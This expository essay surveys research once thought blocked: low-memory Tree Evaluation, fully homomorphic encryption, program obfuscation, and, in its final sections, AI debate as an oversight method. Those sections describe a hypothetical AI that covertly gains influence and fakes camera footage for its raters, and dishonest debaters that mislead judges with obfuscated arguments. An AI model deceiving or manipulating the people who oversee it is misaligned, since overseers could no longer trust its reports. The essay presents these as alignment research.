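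Their 2024 algorithm replaces the exponentially many terms with about $\log k$. It works in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If the field has $m+1$ elements, it contains an element $\omega$ whose powers run through all $m$ non-zero elements, so that $\omega^m = 1$. For a polynomial $q$ of degree less than $m$, old register contents $\tau$ and new values $x$,

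$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} q(\omega^j \tau + x) = q(x).$$

Expanding the left side gives each term that involves $\tau$ a factor $\omega^{jb}$ with $b$ between 1 and $m-1$, and these factors sum to 0 over all $j$. The terms without $\tau$ appear $m$ times, and $m$ equals $-1$ in this field, so only $q(x)$ remains.

For each $j$, the program multiplies the old contents by $\omega^j$, calls itself to add the children's values, adds the polynomial's value to the output, and then undoes the changes. Every level of the tree can use the same registers. For each level, the program stores only which child it is working on and which value of $j$ it has reached. This takes about $\log\log k$ bits instead of $\log k$. Including the registers, a refined version uses about $h \log\log k + \log k$ bits. If $h$ and $\log k$ are both 64, this is 448 bits, compared with 4,096 for the pebbling method, ignoring constant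 factors. In terms of the input length $n$, the bound is $\log n \cdot \log\log n$.

The earlier lower bounds were correct, but Cook and Mertz's algorithm was just outside the classes they covered. It isn't read-once, because it computes the same values many times, and it isn't thrifty, because evaluating the polynomial at unusual points requires every entry in a node's table. Like the symmetry condition in Yannakakis's theorem, these restrictions looked natural to people trying to prove a lower bound, but here they excluded the successful construction.

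### Further progress on Tree Evaluation

Nobody has shown whether Tree Evaluation is in L, but the gap is now small. Goldreich observed that the sum above is a case of polynomial interpolation, which recovers a polynomial of degree $d$ from its values at $d+1$ points. This suggested a limit to improving the formula directly. Manuel Stoeckl avoided this limit by changing the shape of the tree, including the number of children per node, as did Goldreich later in *Solving Tree Evaluation in o(log n · log log n) space* (2024). This change saves a further factor of about $\log\log\log n$ in space.

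The Cook–Mertz algorithm saves memory but takes more time. Each level of the tree multiplies the number of recursive calls by about $\log k$, so the total is more than polynomial when the tree is tall. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) reduces the time to polynomial by using somewhat more memory, $O(\log^{1+\varepsilon} n)$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) connects the algorithm with private information retrieval, a branch of cryptography about querying a database without revealing the query, and uses the connection to find new trade-offs between time and memory.

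The result also has a consequence for formulas. Mauricio Karchmer, Ran Raz and Avi Wigderson had conjectured that when one function takes its inputs from copies of another, the formula depth needed for the combined function is roughly the sum of the depths needed for the two. A similar intuition about memory had turned out to be wrong. Cook and Mertz showed that if the conjecture is true, some problem in L has no formulas of logarithmic depth. Before their 2024 algorithm, the conjecture was still compatible with every problem in L having such formulas.

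### Simulating time with much less memory

In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that a computation of $t$ steps needs at most about $t/\log t$ memory. For 50 years nobody improved on this for multitape Turing machines, a standard model in which a program moves along several tapes one cell at a time. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced the bound to $O(\sqrt{t\log t})$ using the Cook–Mertz algorithm. For a trillion steps, this lowers the memory from about 25 billion bits to about 6 million, ignoring constants. He writes that for decades people seem to have believed that even a bound of $t^{0.99}$ was unachievable, and researchers had derived other theorems from that assumption.

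His proof divides the computation into $t/b$ blocks of $b$ steps:

1. To simulate one block, a program needs only the machine's state and a few stretches of tape, each about $b$ cells long. Each stretch is either as it was at the start or as an earlier block left it.
2. This gives a Tree Evaluation problem. The root is the final block, its children are the blocks it depends on, and so on. The tree has height about $t/b$, and each value has about $b$ bits.
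3. Ordinary evaluation would use about $(t/b) \cdot b = t$ bits, which saves nothing. The Cook–Mertz algorithm uses about $b + (t/b)\log b$, which is smallest when $b$ is about $\sqrt{t \log t}$.

The tree is exponentially large because the same block appears on many paths, but the program never stores the whole tree. To find which earlier blocks each block depends on, the program tries every possible record of how the tape heads move from one stretch to the next. If a record is wrong, the program detects a mismatch at some node and passes a failure message up to the root.

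The simulation is far too slow for practical use, since evaluating the polynomials takes time exponential in $b$. It also doesn't extend to computers that can jump to any memory location, unless the pattern of jumps is predictable. But it gives a new lower bound by showing that some problems that need only $n$ bits of memory must take nearly $n^2$ steps on a multitape machine. Reducing the memory to $t^\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ would prove that some problems solvable in polynomial memory are not in P. Applying the method to each block in turn doesn't achieve this, because each node has to evaluate a polynomial as well as simulate the machine.

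The simulation also implies that a computer can evaluate a circuit with $s$ gates in $\sqrt{s}$ memory, up to logarithmic factors. Shalunov (2025) improved this bound in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* by reducing circuits directly to Tree Evaluation, without going through Turing machines. A proof that Tree Evaluation is in L would also improve the memory bound for computations that take time $t$ to $O(\sqrt{t})$.

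Williams considers it fortunate that he found his reduction after the Cook–Mertz algorithm. The reduction shows that solving Tree Evaluation in much less memory than the pebbling method would improve a simulation that had stood for 50 years. If the reduction had come first, he thinks the community, himself included, would probably have called it a "barrier", and people might have taken it as a reason to stop looking for such an algorithm. The natural proofs theorem similarly shows that a natural proof would break pseudorandom generators thought to be secure. Reading either result as a barrier means treating an unexpected consequence as evidence against whatever implies it, and for Tree Evaluation that consequence turned out to be true.

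## Fully homomorphic encryption and program obfuscation

Fully homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. Program obfuscation makes a program's code unintelligible but leaves its behaviour unchanged. Cryptographers proposed both in the 1970s, and more than thirty years passed before anyone had a plausible construction of either. Nobody proved fully homomorphic encryption impossible in that time. A 2001 proof showed that obfuscation was impossible, but only under its most natural definition, and a weaker kind later turned out to be achievable.

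### What fully homomorphic encryption requires

Suppose a company keeps its encrypted files on someone else's server and wants the server to find every file that mentions a certain name. With ordinary encryption, the server can only send everything back. A fully homomorphic scheme adds a public procedure, Evaluate, that takes encryptions of $m_1, \dots, m_t$ and any efficiently computable function $f$ and produces an encryption of $f(m_1, \dots, m_t)$. The server can run Evaluate without the secret key, and it learns nothing about the data or the result.

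The definition must also exclude the trivial solution in which Evaluate attaches a description of $f$ to the ciphertexts and leaves the user to decrypt them and compute $f$ herself. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry therefore requires that the output be the same size as a freshly encrypted message and take the same work to decrypt, however complicated $f$ is.

An encryption scheme is fully homomorphic if it lets users add and multiply encrypted bits modulo 2 any number of times, because these operations can express every gate of a circuit, as in arithmetisation.

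### Thirty years of partial schemes

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos posed the problem in 1978. In his doctoral thesis, *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, Gentry (2009) supposes that an accidental property of the RSA cryptosystem led them to it. RSA encrypts a message $m$ as $m^e$ modulo $N$, and since $m_1^e m_2^e = (m_1 m_2)^e$, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product. Rivest and his colleagues asked what one could do with a scheme that allowed every operation, and proposed several candidates, which other cryptographers broke.

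Later schemes were secure but limited. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's scheme could only add encrypted bits, and Taher ElGamal's could only multiply. A scheme by Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim could compute quadratic formulas, which need only one round of multiplication. "Polly Cracker", by Michael Fellows and Neal Koblitz, could compute any circuit, but its ciphertexts grew exponentially with the circuit's depth, as did those of several other schemes.

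Someone looking for a pattern in these failures could reasonably have suspected an obstruction, and there was also an intuitive argument for one. Gentry compares homomorphic encryption to a locked glovebox in which a jeweller's workers can assemble a ring but can't take the gold out. One would expect more flexible gloves to be easier to cut through.

In 1996 Boneh and Richard Lipton proved a theorem that partly supports this intuition. Under a plausible assumption from number theory, if a scheme allows both addition and multiplication modulo some number $n$ and is deterministic, so that each message has only one encryption, an attacker can break it in subexponential time, which is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. The same is true if anyone can tell whether two ciphertexts contain the same message. Wim van Dam, Sean Hallgren and Lawrence Ip later showed that a quantum computer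 could break all of these schemes in polynomial time.

But cryptographers already had a reason to avoid deterministic encryption. If an attacker suspects that a message is "yes", she can encrypt "yes" herself and compare the ciphertexts. Since Goldwasser and Micali's work, the usual requirement has been semantic security, which means that an attacker can't tell apart the encryptions of two messages, even if she picks the messages. This requires many possible ciphertexts for each message, so Boneh and Lipton's theorem doesn't apply. The glovebox intuition also fails here. Evaluate uses only public information, so an attacker could work it out and run it anyway. If breaking the encryption would solve some hard problem, it still would after someone discovers how to compute on the ciphertexts.

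Gentry aimed for semantic security because a stronger form is impossible for fully homomorphic encryption. The stronger form would protect a message even from an attacker who can have any other ciphertext decrypted. Such an attacker can add an encryption of 0 to the ciphertext she wants to read, which gives a different ciphertext for the same message, and ask for the decryption of that.

Boneh still considered fully homomorphic encryption an open problem after his own negative result. Gentry recalls that about four years before the thesis, Boneh presented the problem to newly admitted doctoral students at Stanford and promised an immediate diploma to anyone who solved it.

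### Noise and bootstrapping

Gentry's original construction uses lattices, but a later version, by Marten van Dijk, Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit, one picks a small number, called the noise, that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of $p$. To decrypt, one finds the distance from the ciphertext to the nearest multiple of $p$ and checks whether it is even or odd.

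Let $p = 101$. We can encrypt 1 as $5 + 7 \cdot 101 = 712$ and 0 as $4 + 3 \cdot 101 = 307$. The sum of the ciphertexts, 1,019, is 9 more than a multiple of 101, and 9 is odd, so it decrypts to $1 + 0 = 1$. Their product, 218,584, is 20 more than a multiple of 101, and 20 is even, so it decrypts to $1 \cdot 0 = 0$. But if we multiply the product by 712 again, the noise grows to $20 \cdot 5 = 100$. The result is 1 below the nearest multiple of 101, so it decrypts to 1 instead of 0.

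Real keys are much larger, but the same thing happens. In one of Gentry's example settings, the noise starts at $\lambda$ bits and the key has $\lambda^2$ bits, where $\lambda$ sets the security level. Each round of multiplication roughly doubles the length of the noise, so with $\lambda = 128$ there is room for about six rounds. Gentry calls a scheme with this limit "somewhat homomorphic". Earlier schemes based on lattices and error-correcting codes had a similar error that grew with each operation.

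Decryption removes the noise, but the server can't decrypt without the secret key. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is to carry out the decryption in encrypted form:

1. The user publishes an encryption of each bit of her secret key.
2. When a ciphertext $c$ for a message $m$ becomes too noisy, the server writes the decryption of $c$ as a circuit. The server knows $c$, so the circuit's only unknown input is the key.
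3. The server runs Evaluate on this circuit with the encrypted key bits. Decrypting $c$ gives $m$, so the output is a new encryption of $m$.

If $c$ can still be decrypted, the new ciphertext has only the noise from evaluating the decryption circuit, however noisy $c$ was. So if a scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit and one further operation, the server can refresh the ciphertexts before each operation and compute indefinitely. In Gentry's analogy, the gloves on the jeweller's gloveboxes stiffen after a minute. She gives the worker a second box with the key to the first locked inside it. He pushes the first box into the second through a slot, opens it there and continues working with the second box's gloves.

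Earlier schemes had tried to make addition and multiplication work indefinitely. Bootstrapping reduced the problem to making them work long enough to run the scheme's own decryption, so Gentry looked for a scheme with simple decryption. RSA and ElGamal were poor candidates because decryption in both uses exponentiation, which nobody knows how to do with a shallow circuit. Decryption with lattices is much simpler, so he chose ideal lattices, which are regular grids of points with their own addition and multiplication.

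The decryption circuit was still slightly too deep. Gentry therefore put a hint about the secret key in the public key, so that whoever encrypts a message can do part of the decryption work in advance. To prove the scheme secure, he had to assume that a lattice problem is hard and that this hint doesn't reveal too much. Publishing the secret key encrypted under its own public key requires a third assumption. A chain of different keys avoids that assumption but limits in advance the depth of the circuits the scheme can evaluate.

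Gentry's somewhat homomorphic scheme has the same growth that defeated earlier schemes, but those failures didn't show that the growth had to accumulate.

### Why virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman suggested that a "one-way compiler" might provide public-key encryption, before they had any such system. One would take a private-key encryption program with the key inside, make its code incomprehensible, and publish it. Obfuscation would also give homomorphic encryption, since one could publish an obfuscated program that decrypts two bits, computes with them and encrypts the result.

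Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper that they first presented in 2001, asked what an obfuscator should guarantee. Their answer was that the code should be a virtual black box, which means that anything one can efficiently learn from the code, one can also efficiently learn by running the program on inputs of one's choice. More precisely, let $O(P)$ be the obfuscated version of a program $P$. For every efficient attacker $A$ that outputs a single bit, there must be an efficient simulator $S$, which can only run $P$ and knows its length, such that

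$$\left|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^P = 1]\right|$$

is negligible.

The restriction to a single bit makes the theorem stronger. If attackers could output whole programs, the definition would fail trivially, because the attacker could output $O(P)$, while a simulator usually can't reconstruct a working program from a limited number of inputs and outputs.

The proof uses two programs with the same two secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each $k$ bits long:

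- $C$ holds the secret. It outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$ and outputs all zeros otherwise.
- $D$ recognises code that knows the secret. It takes a program as input, runs it on $\alpha$ for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who has the code of both programs can give $C$ to $D$ as input, and $D$ outputs 1. Obfuscating $C$ makes no difference, because $D$ only runs it. If we replace $C$ with a program that always outputs zeros, $D$ outputs 0, unless $\beta$ is all zeros. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart.

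A simulator that can only run the programs almost certainly can't. $C$ returns only zeros unless the simulator guesses $\alpha$, and the simulator has no code for $C$ to give to $D$. If it writes its own program for $D$, that program has to output $\beta$ on $\alpha$, which again requires a lucky guess. With $k = 128$, each guess has about a one in $3 \times 10^{38}$ chance of being right.

We can combine $C$ and $D$ into a single program that nobody can obfuscate, using an extra input bit to choose between them. The attacker fixes this bit to 0 to get one program and to 1 to get the other, then runs the second on the first.

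Circuits need a further idea because they accept inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated circuit may be too long for $D$ to read. Barak and colleagues therefore changed $D$ so that it doesn't have to read $C$. The new $D$ gives out encryptions of the bits of $\alpha$, computes any gate on two encrypted bits, and reveals $\alpha$ to anyone who supplies encryptions of the bits of $\beta$. An attacker with the code of $C$ can use $D$ to run it gate by gate on the encrypted $\alpha$. This produces an encryption of $\beta$, which she gives to $D$ to get $\alpha$. Someone without the code has only ciphertexts that she can't read. In effect $D$ provides homomorphic encryption, but it holds the key and does the computing itself, so the proof didn't need the fully homomorphic encryption that Gentry later constructed.

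This version assumes that one-way functions exist. But any efficient obfuscator that met the definition would imply that they do, so efficient virtual black-box obfuscation of all programs is unconditionally impossible. Cryptographers have no comparable theorem about building key agreement from one-way functions, where the black-box separation rules out only one method of construction.

Barak and colleagues also showed that several obvious ways around the theorem fail. Assuming one-way functions exist, the theorem still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or if the obfuscated program occasionally makes mistakes. Under a stronger assumption, such as the hardness of factoring, it holds even for a very weak class of circuits. They constructed encryption and signature schemes that meet the usual definitions of security, but anyone can extract the secret key from any code that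 runs them. However, they called their examples somewhat contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating particular useful programs. Others had already found ways to obfuscate functions that output 1 on exactly one input, as a password check does.

### The weaker definition

In the same paper, Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which only has to make equivalent programs of the same size indistinguishable. For instance, $(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$ and $4xy$ are always equal, so if both are padded to the same length and one is obfuscated, nobody should be able to tell which one it was. Sahai and Waters later used iO to get public-key encryption from one-way functions.

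The impossibility proof doesn't apply to indistinguishability obfuscation. The proof relies on programs whose secret one can extract from any code that computes the same function. Indistinguishability obfuscation only has to hide the differences between versions of a program, so it allows a secret to leak if every version leaks it equally.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is also possible if efficiency doesn't matter. The obfuscator can replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function, so equivalent circuits of the same size have identical obfuscations. If P equals NP, a computer can find that first circuit efficiently. An unconditional proof that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is impossible would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. As with key agreement, such a proof was out of reach, but one that assumed that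 one-way functions exist was still conceivable.

None of this made a construction look likely. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, recalls that he and his co-authors "had no idea" whether anyone could achieve the weaker definition or whether it would be useful, and writes that it could easily have seemed the worst of both worlds.

One reason was that it still looked extremely hard to achieve. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program could check this for a given even number, and another could always answer "true". If the conjecture is correct, the two compute the same function and an obfuscator must make them indistinguishable, even though nobody has proved that they are equivalent.

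It was also unclear what the weaker guarantee would protect. Suppose Barak wants to give a colleague a program that decrypts only his emails about one project. To show that obfuscation protects the decryption key inside, he would seem to need an equivalent program that doesn't reveal the key. But if he had such a program, he could send that program without obfuscating it.

### The 2013 candidate

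Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published the first candidate construction in 2013. They also showed how to use it for the selective decryption in Barak's example, although by a less direct route than virtual black-box obfuscation would have allowed. Barak outlines the main ideas of the construction:

1. Encrypt the program with fully homomorphic encryption. Anyone can now run it, but the result is encrypted, so what remains is essentially to obfuscate the decryption function.
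2. That function has a circuit of logarithmic depth. By Barrington's theorem, which also helped to inspire the Tree Evaluation algorithm, one can compute it by multiplying a sequence of $5 \times 5$ matrices in an order that depends on the input.
3. Publish the entries of the matrices in an encoded form that lets users add and multiply them and test whether two results are equal, but is meant to reveal nothing else.

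The encoding in the last step is called a multilinear map. Garg, Gentry and Halevi had proposed the first candidate the year before by modifying a homomorphic encryption scheme. They published partial information about its secret key. This was enough to test ciphertexts for equality but, as far as they knew, not to decrypt them. An equality test is also one of the features that expose a scheme to Boneh and Lipton's attack, though that attack takes more than polynomial time.

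Barak calls this a "candidate" because the main argument for its security was that nobody had broken it. He and others had proved that attackers who only add, multiply and test for equality can't break certain versions, but an attacker can also use the raw bits of the encodings. The construction was also far from practical. In an early implementation, obfuscating a circuit of 16 OR gates produced 31 gigabytes of output.

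### Attacks, repairs and better assumptions

The paper that proposed the first candidate multilinear maps already contained an attack showing that they didn't meet some natural definitions of security, and other cryptographers soon extended the attack. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, describe repeated cycles in which researchers broke and then repaired constructions and assumptions. Many constructions had no security proof, and others relied on assumptions that their designers had introduced just for the proof.

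Another repair would have done little to restore confidence in multilinear maps, so researchers tried to depend on them less. The degree of a multilinear map is the number of encoded values one can multiply together, and a series of papers reduced the required degree to three. This didn't help by itself, because the only candidates for degree three were the earlier maps, which were open to the same attacks.

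Cryptographers had much more confidence in maps of degree two, called bilinear maps, which they had used since 2000. Several groups found constructions that combined bilinear maps with new kinds of pseudorandom generator. Other researchers broke some of these generators, but Jain and colleagues write that studying the limits of the attacks helped them design generators that resisted every known attack. These failures helped to specify a construction that would work, as happened when Lynch's group worked out why their impossibility proofs for mutual exclusion had failed.

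Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, finally built an obfuscator whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for other reasons. By 2022 they needed only three:

- Random linear equations are hard to solve when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. This assumption is called learning parity with noise, and the related problem of decoding random codes goes back to the 1950s.
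- There is a pseudorandom generator that turns $n$ bits into $n^{1+\tau}$ bits, for some $\tau > 0$, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Goldreich proposed generators of this kind about twenty years earlier.
- In certain groups with a bilinear map, an attacker who sees $g^x$, $g^y$, $g^{xr}$ and $g^{ys}$ can't tell $g^{r+s}$ from a random element. Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham introduced this assumption in 2004.

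If all three hold in a strong form, in which efficient attackers have at most a subexponentially small advantage, then indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all polynomial-size circuits.

The result is still conditional, and Jain and colleagues listed two large gaps in 2022. The construction is too complex for practical use. It also essentially depends on bilinear maps, and a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time. They hoped for a replacement based on problems thought to resist quantum attacks, such as learning with errors, in which every equation has a small error. Their 2020 construction also used that problem but still needed bilinear maps.

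Practical obfuscation has a much worse record. At a 2021 contest for programs protected by heuristic methods, participants broke all 97 entries before it ended. These failures were evidence against quick, informal methods, which are a much smaller class than obfuscators in general. They were not strong evidence of an obstruction, because a construction with a security proof had appeared a year earlier.

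### Did the theorem discourage research?

Twelve years passed between the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation and the first candidate, perhaps because the 2001 impossibility theorem discouraged researchers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that obfuscation is impossible "even under very weak formalizations", and in the introduction that the virtual black-box paradigm was "inherently flawed". Someone who read only those sections could have concluded that further work on obfuscation was pointless.

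But the same introduction calls it important and interesting to find out whether other forms of obfuscation are possible, and some researchers took up the question. The 2010 version of the paper lists about ten later works. Several obfuscate simple functions such as password checks, one obfuscates a program that converts ciphertexts from one key to another, and Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum studied a definition close to indistinguishability obfuscation. None of the works it describes offers an obfuscator for all programs. This could mean that researchers were discouraged, or that the problem was too hard at the time.

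Barak's account favours the second explanation. He attributes the 2013 candidate to recent advances in cryptography. The candidate relied on fully homomorphic encryption, from 2009, and multilinear maps, and it appeared within about a year of the first plausible multilinear map in 2012. The search for such maps did not depend on interest in obfuscation, since Boneh and Alice Silverberg had already described other uses for them in 2002.

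There is little first-hand evidence about whether the theorem discouraged anyone. Barak doesn't say, and neither do Jain and colleagues. The people most likely to write about the history of obfuscation are those who kept working on it. Sahai, for example, worked on the 2001 theorem, the 2013 candidate and the 2020 construction. In a talk about the 2020 construction, Sahai called constructing iO "perhaps the most consequential open problem in the foundations of cryptography" of the preceding several years. Someone who read the theorem in 2001 and chose another subject would have had little reason to record that decision.

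Still, long delays can occur without a discouraging theorem. Fully homomorphic encryption took 31 years to construct, although no theorem had ruled out semantically secure schemes.

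## AI debate and eliciting latent knowledge

Barak and his colleagues could prove virtual black-box obfuscation impossible because they had first defined it precisely. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, rarely have such a precise definition. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, described a way to search for solutions and obstructions without one.

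### Proposals and failure stories

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training algorithm that avoids this no matter what neural networks turn out to learn. The algorithm must also be competitive, so that developers don't have to give up much usefulness for safety. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a failure story, a plausible account of how the algorithm leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds even one, he rules the algorithm out.

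In Christiano's first example, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that covertly gains influence, takes over the cameras, and shows a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world. He tests it by adding detail, such as how the AI would take over the cameras, and checking for contradictions.

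When every algorithm he has looks doomed and he can't think of a new one, he goes back to the failure stories to look for inconsistencies, and may add an assumption about the world that excludes some of them. If the stories hold up, he tries to unify them into an account of why alignment could be impossible. He counts this as a second "victory condition", because it would show what makes the problem hard and what further assumptions any working approach would need. Lynch similarly advises alternating between algorithms and impossibility proofs. But her search can end in a theorem because her problems are precise enough, whereas a story about the world always leaves something unspecified.

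In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, though he admitted that this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of his reasons was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none. Even for P versus NP, researchers have found barriers that at least explain why it is hard to settle. He conceded that alignment is much less precisely stated than these problems, but pointed out that early cryptographers also worked with stories about how an attacker might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security.

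### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. If one agent lies, the other can win by exposing the lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a step that calls a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the system in use runs a different version. The human judge then only has to check the version number.

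Debate can save an enormous amount of work because it follows a single path through an argument. If each claim splits into two smaller ones, thirty rounds of splitting produce about a billion claims at the bottom, but a debate reaches only one of them. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can in principle settle any problem that computers can solve with polynomial memory, assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected this of real debaters, but researchers hoped that an AI's compact internal concepts would let it navigate an argument far too large to write out. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that an alignment technique should be able to extract everything the model knows.

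### Rule changes in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters and judges. The debates were about physics problems. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions in a test of critical reasoning correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be too hard to judge unaided. Dishonest debaters found several ways to exploit the rules, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

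- Some debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from weak points. The new rules made both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continued with one of these. Whoever won the last round won the debate.
- Some made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued. Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had read only that far could answer instead.
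- Some made claims that were each true but misleading in combination. The opponent could now also open a debate about which answer the claims supported.
- A debater who could choose the next topic might return to the same question for ever, so choosing now cost part of the debater's score.

Probabilities caused another problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true but about 5.3 less when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

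### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found no rule change that stops one other tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with a false step that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. The debate then follows one branch and almost certainly ends at a true statement, so the dishonest debater wins.

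For example, a quick test shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but nobody has managed to factor it. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, split the possible factors into two ranges, and say that neither range contains a factor. At least one of the two claims about the ranges is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

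Barnes and Christiano also describe a recipe that works for any false claim $X$ in formal logic. The dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement $B$ with a 50% chance of being true and replaces $X$ with two claims:

$$B \Rightarrow X \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X.$$

Together these imply $X$. Since $X$ is false, the first is false if $B$ is true, and the second is false if $B$ is false. So exactly one is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether $B$ is true can't tell which. If $X$ had been true, both would have been true. The dishonest debater can split each new claim in the same way, using a new unrelated statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

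The recipe is looser in ordinary language. The debater looks for a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying.

### Why the problem looked general

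Honest arguments can be as long as obfuscated ones and depend as much on every step being correct, so these features don't reliably distinguish the two. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at the end of a branch. A dishonest opponent could also say that there must be a mistake somewhere, without being able to find it. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument whose checked steps nearly always turn out to be true.

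The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related proposal in which people answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for AI assistants. The assistants may be unable to answer some of these smaller questions, and people can't always notice this without checking the whole tree of questions.

Theory supported the same conclusion. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can essentially trust only conclusions whose full proof a debater could write out for a checker. This loses most of the advantage shown by the 2018 theorem, since someone able to check a full proof could have both sides write out their entire arguments and skip the debate.

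Obfuscated arguments were stronger evidence of an obstruction than the earlier failures, evasion and ambiguity. Those had each exploited a particular rule, whereas there was a method for producing more obfuscated arguments and a reason why the judge couldn't tell them from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they couldn't see how to distinguish the two, but they didn't prove that no debate protocol can. They also identified arguments that would avoid the problem because they are either short enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

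### Prover–estimator debate

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided obfuscated arguments by making debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check. This gives up the main advantage of debate, since the coding AI in the earlier example would have to document how and why every piece of its program works. The following year they proposed prover–estimator debate, which still splits arguments into smaller claims but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw.

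The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if Bob's estimate supports her answer. In simplified form, each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the current claim would hold.
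3. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts with Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he can consistently give the original claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she gains nothing on average, and Bob defeats the obfuscated argument without finding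 the flaw.

Suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives her true claim a probability of 0. Bob can either keep giving false estimates until the human judge exposes him in the last round, or switch to true ones before then and contradict what he said earlier. The stakes grow from round to round, so in either case Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Bob can avoid being caught if Alice's argument depends on too many subclaims at once. Suppose the claim holds only if 100 subclaims are all true, and they are. Bob can again say that exactly one is false and assign each a 99% probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by picking any of them.

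### The stability assumption

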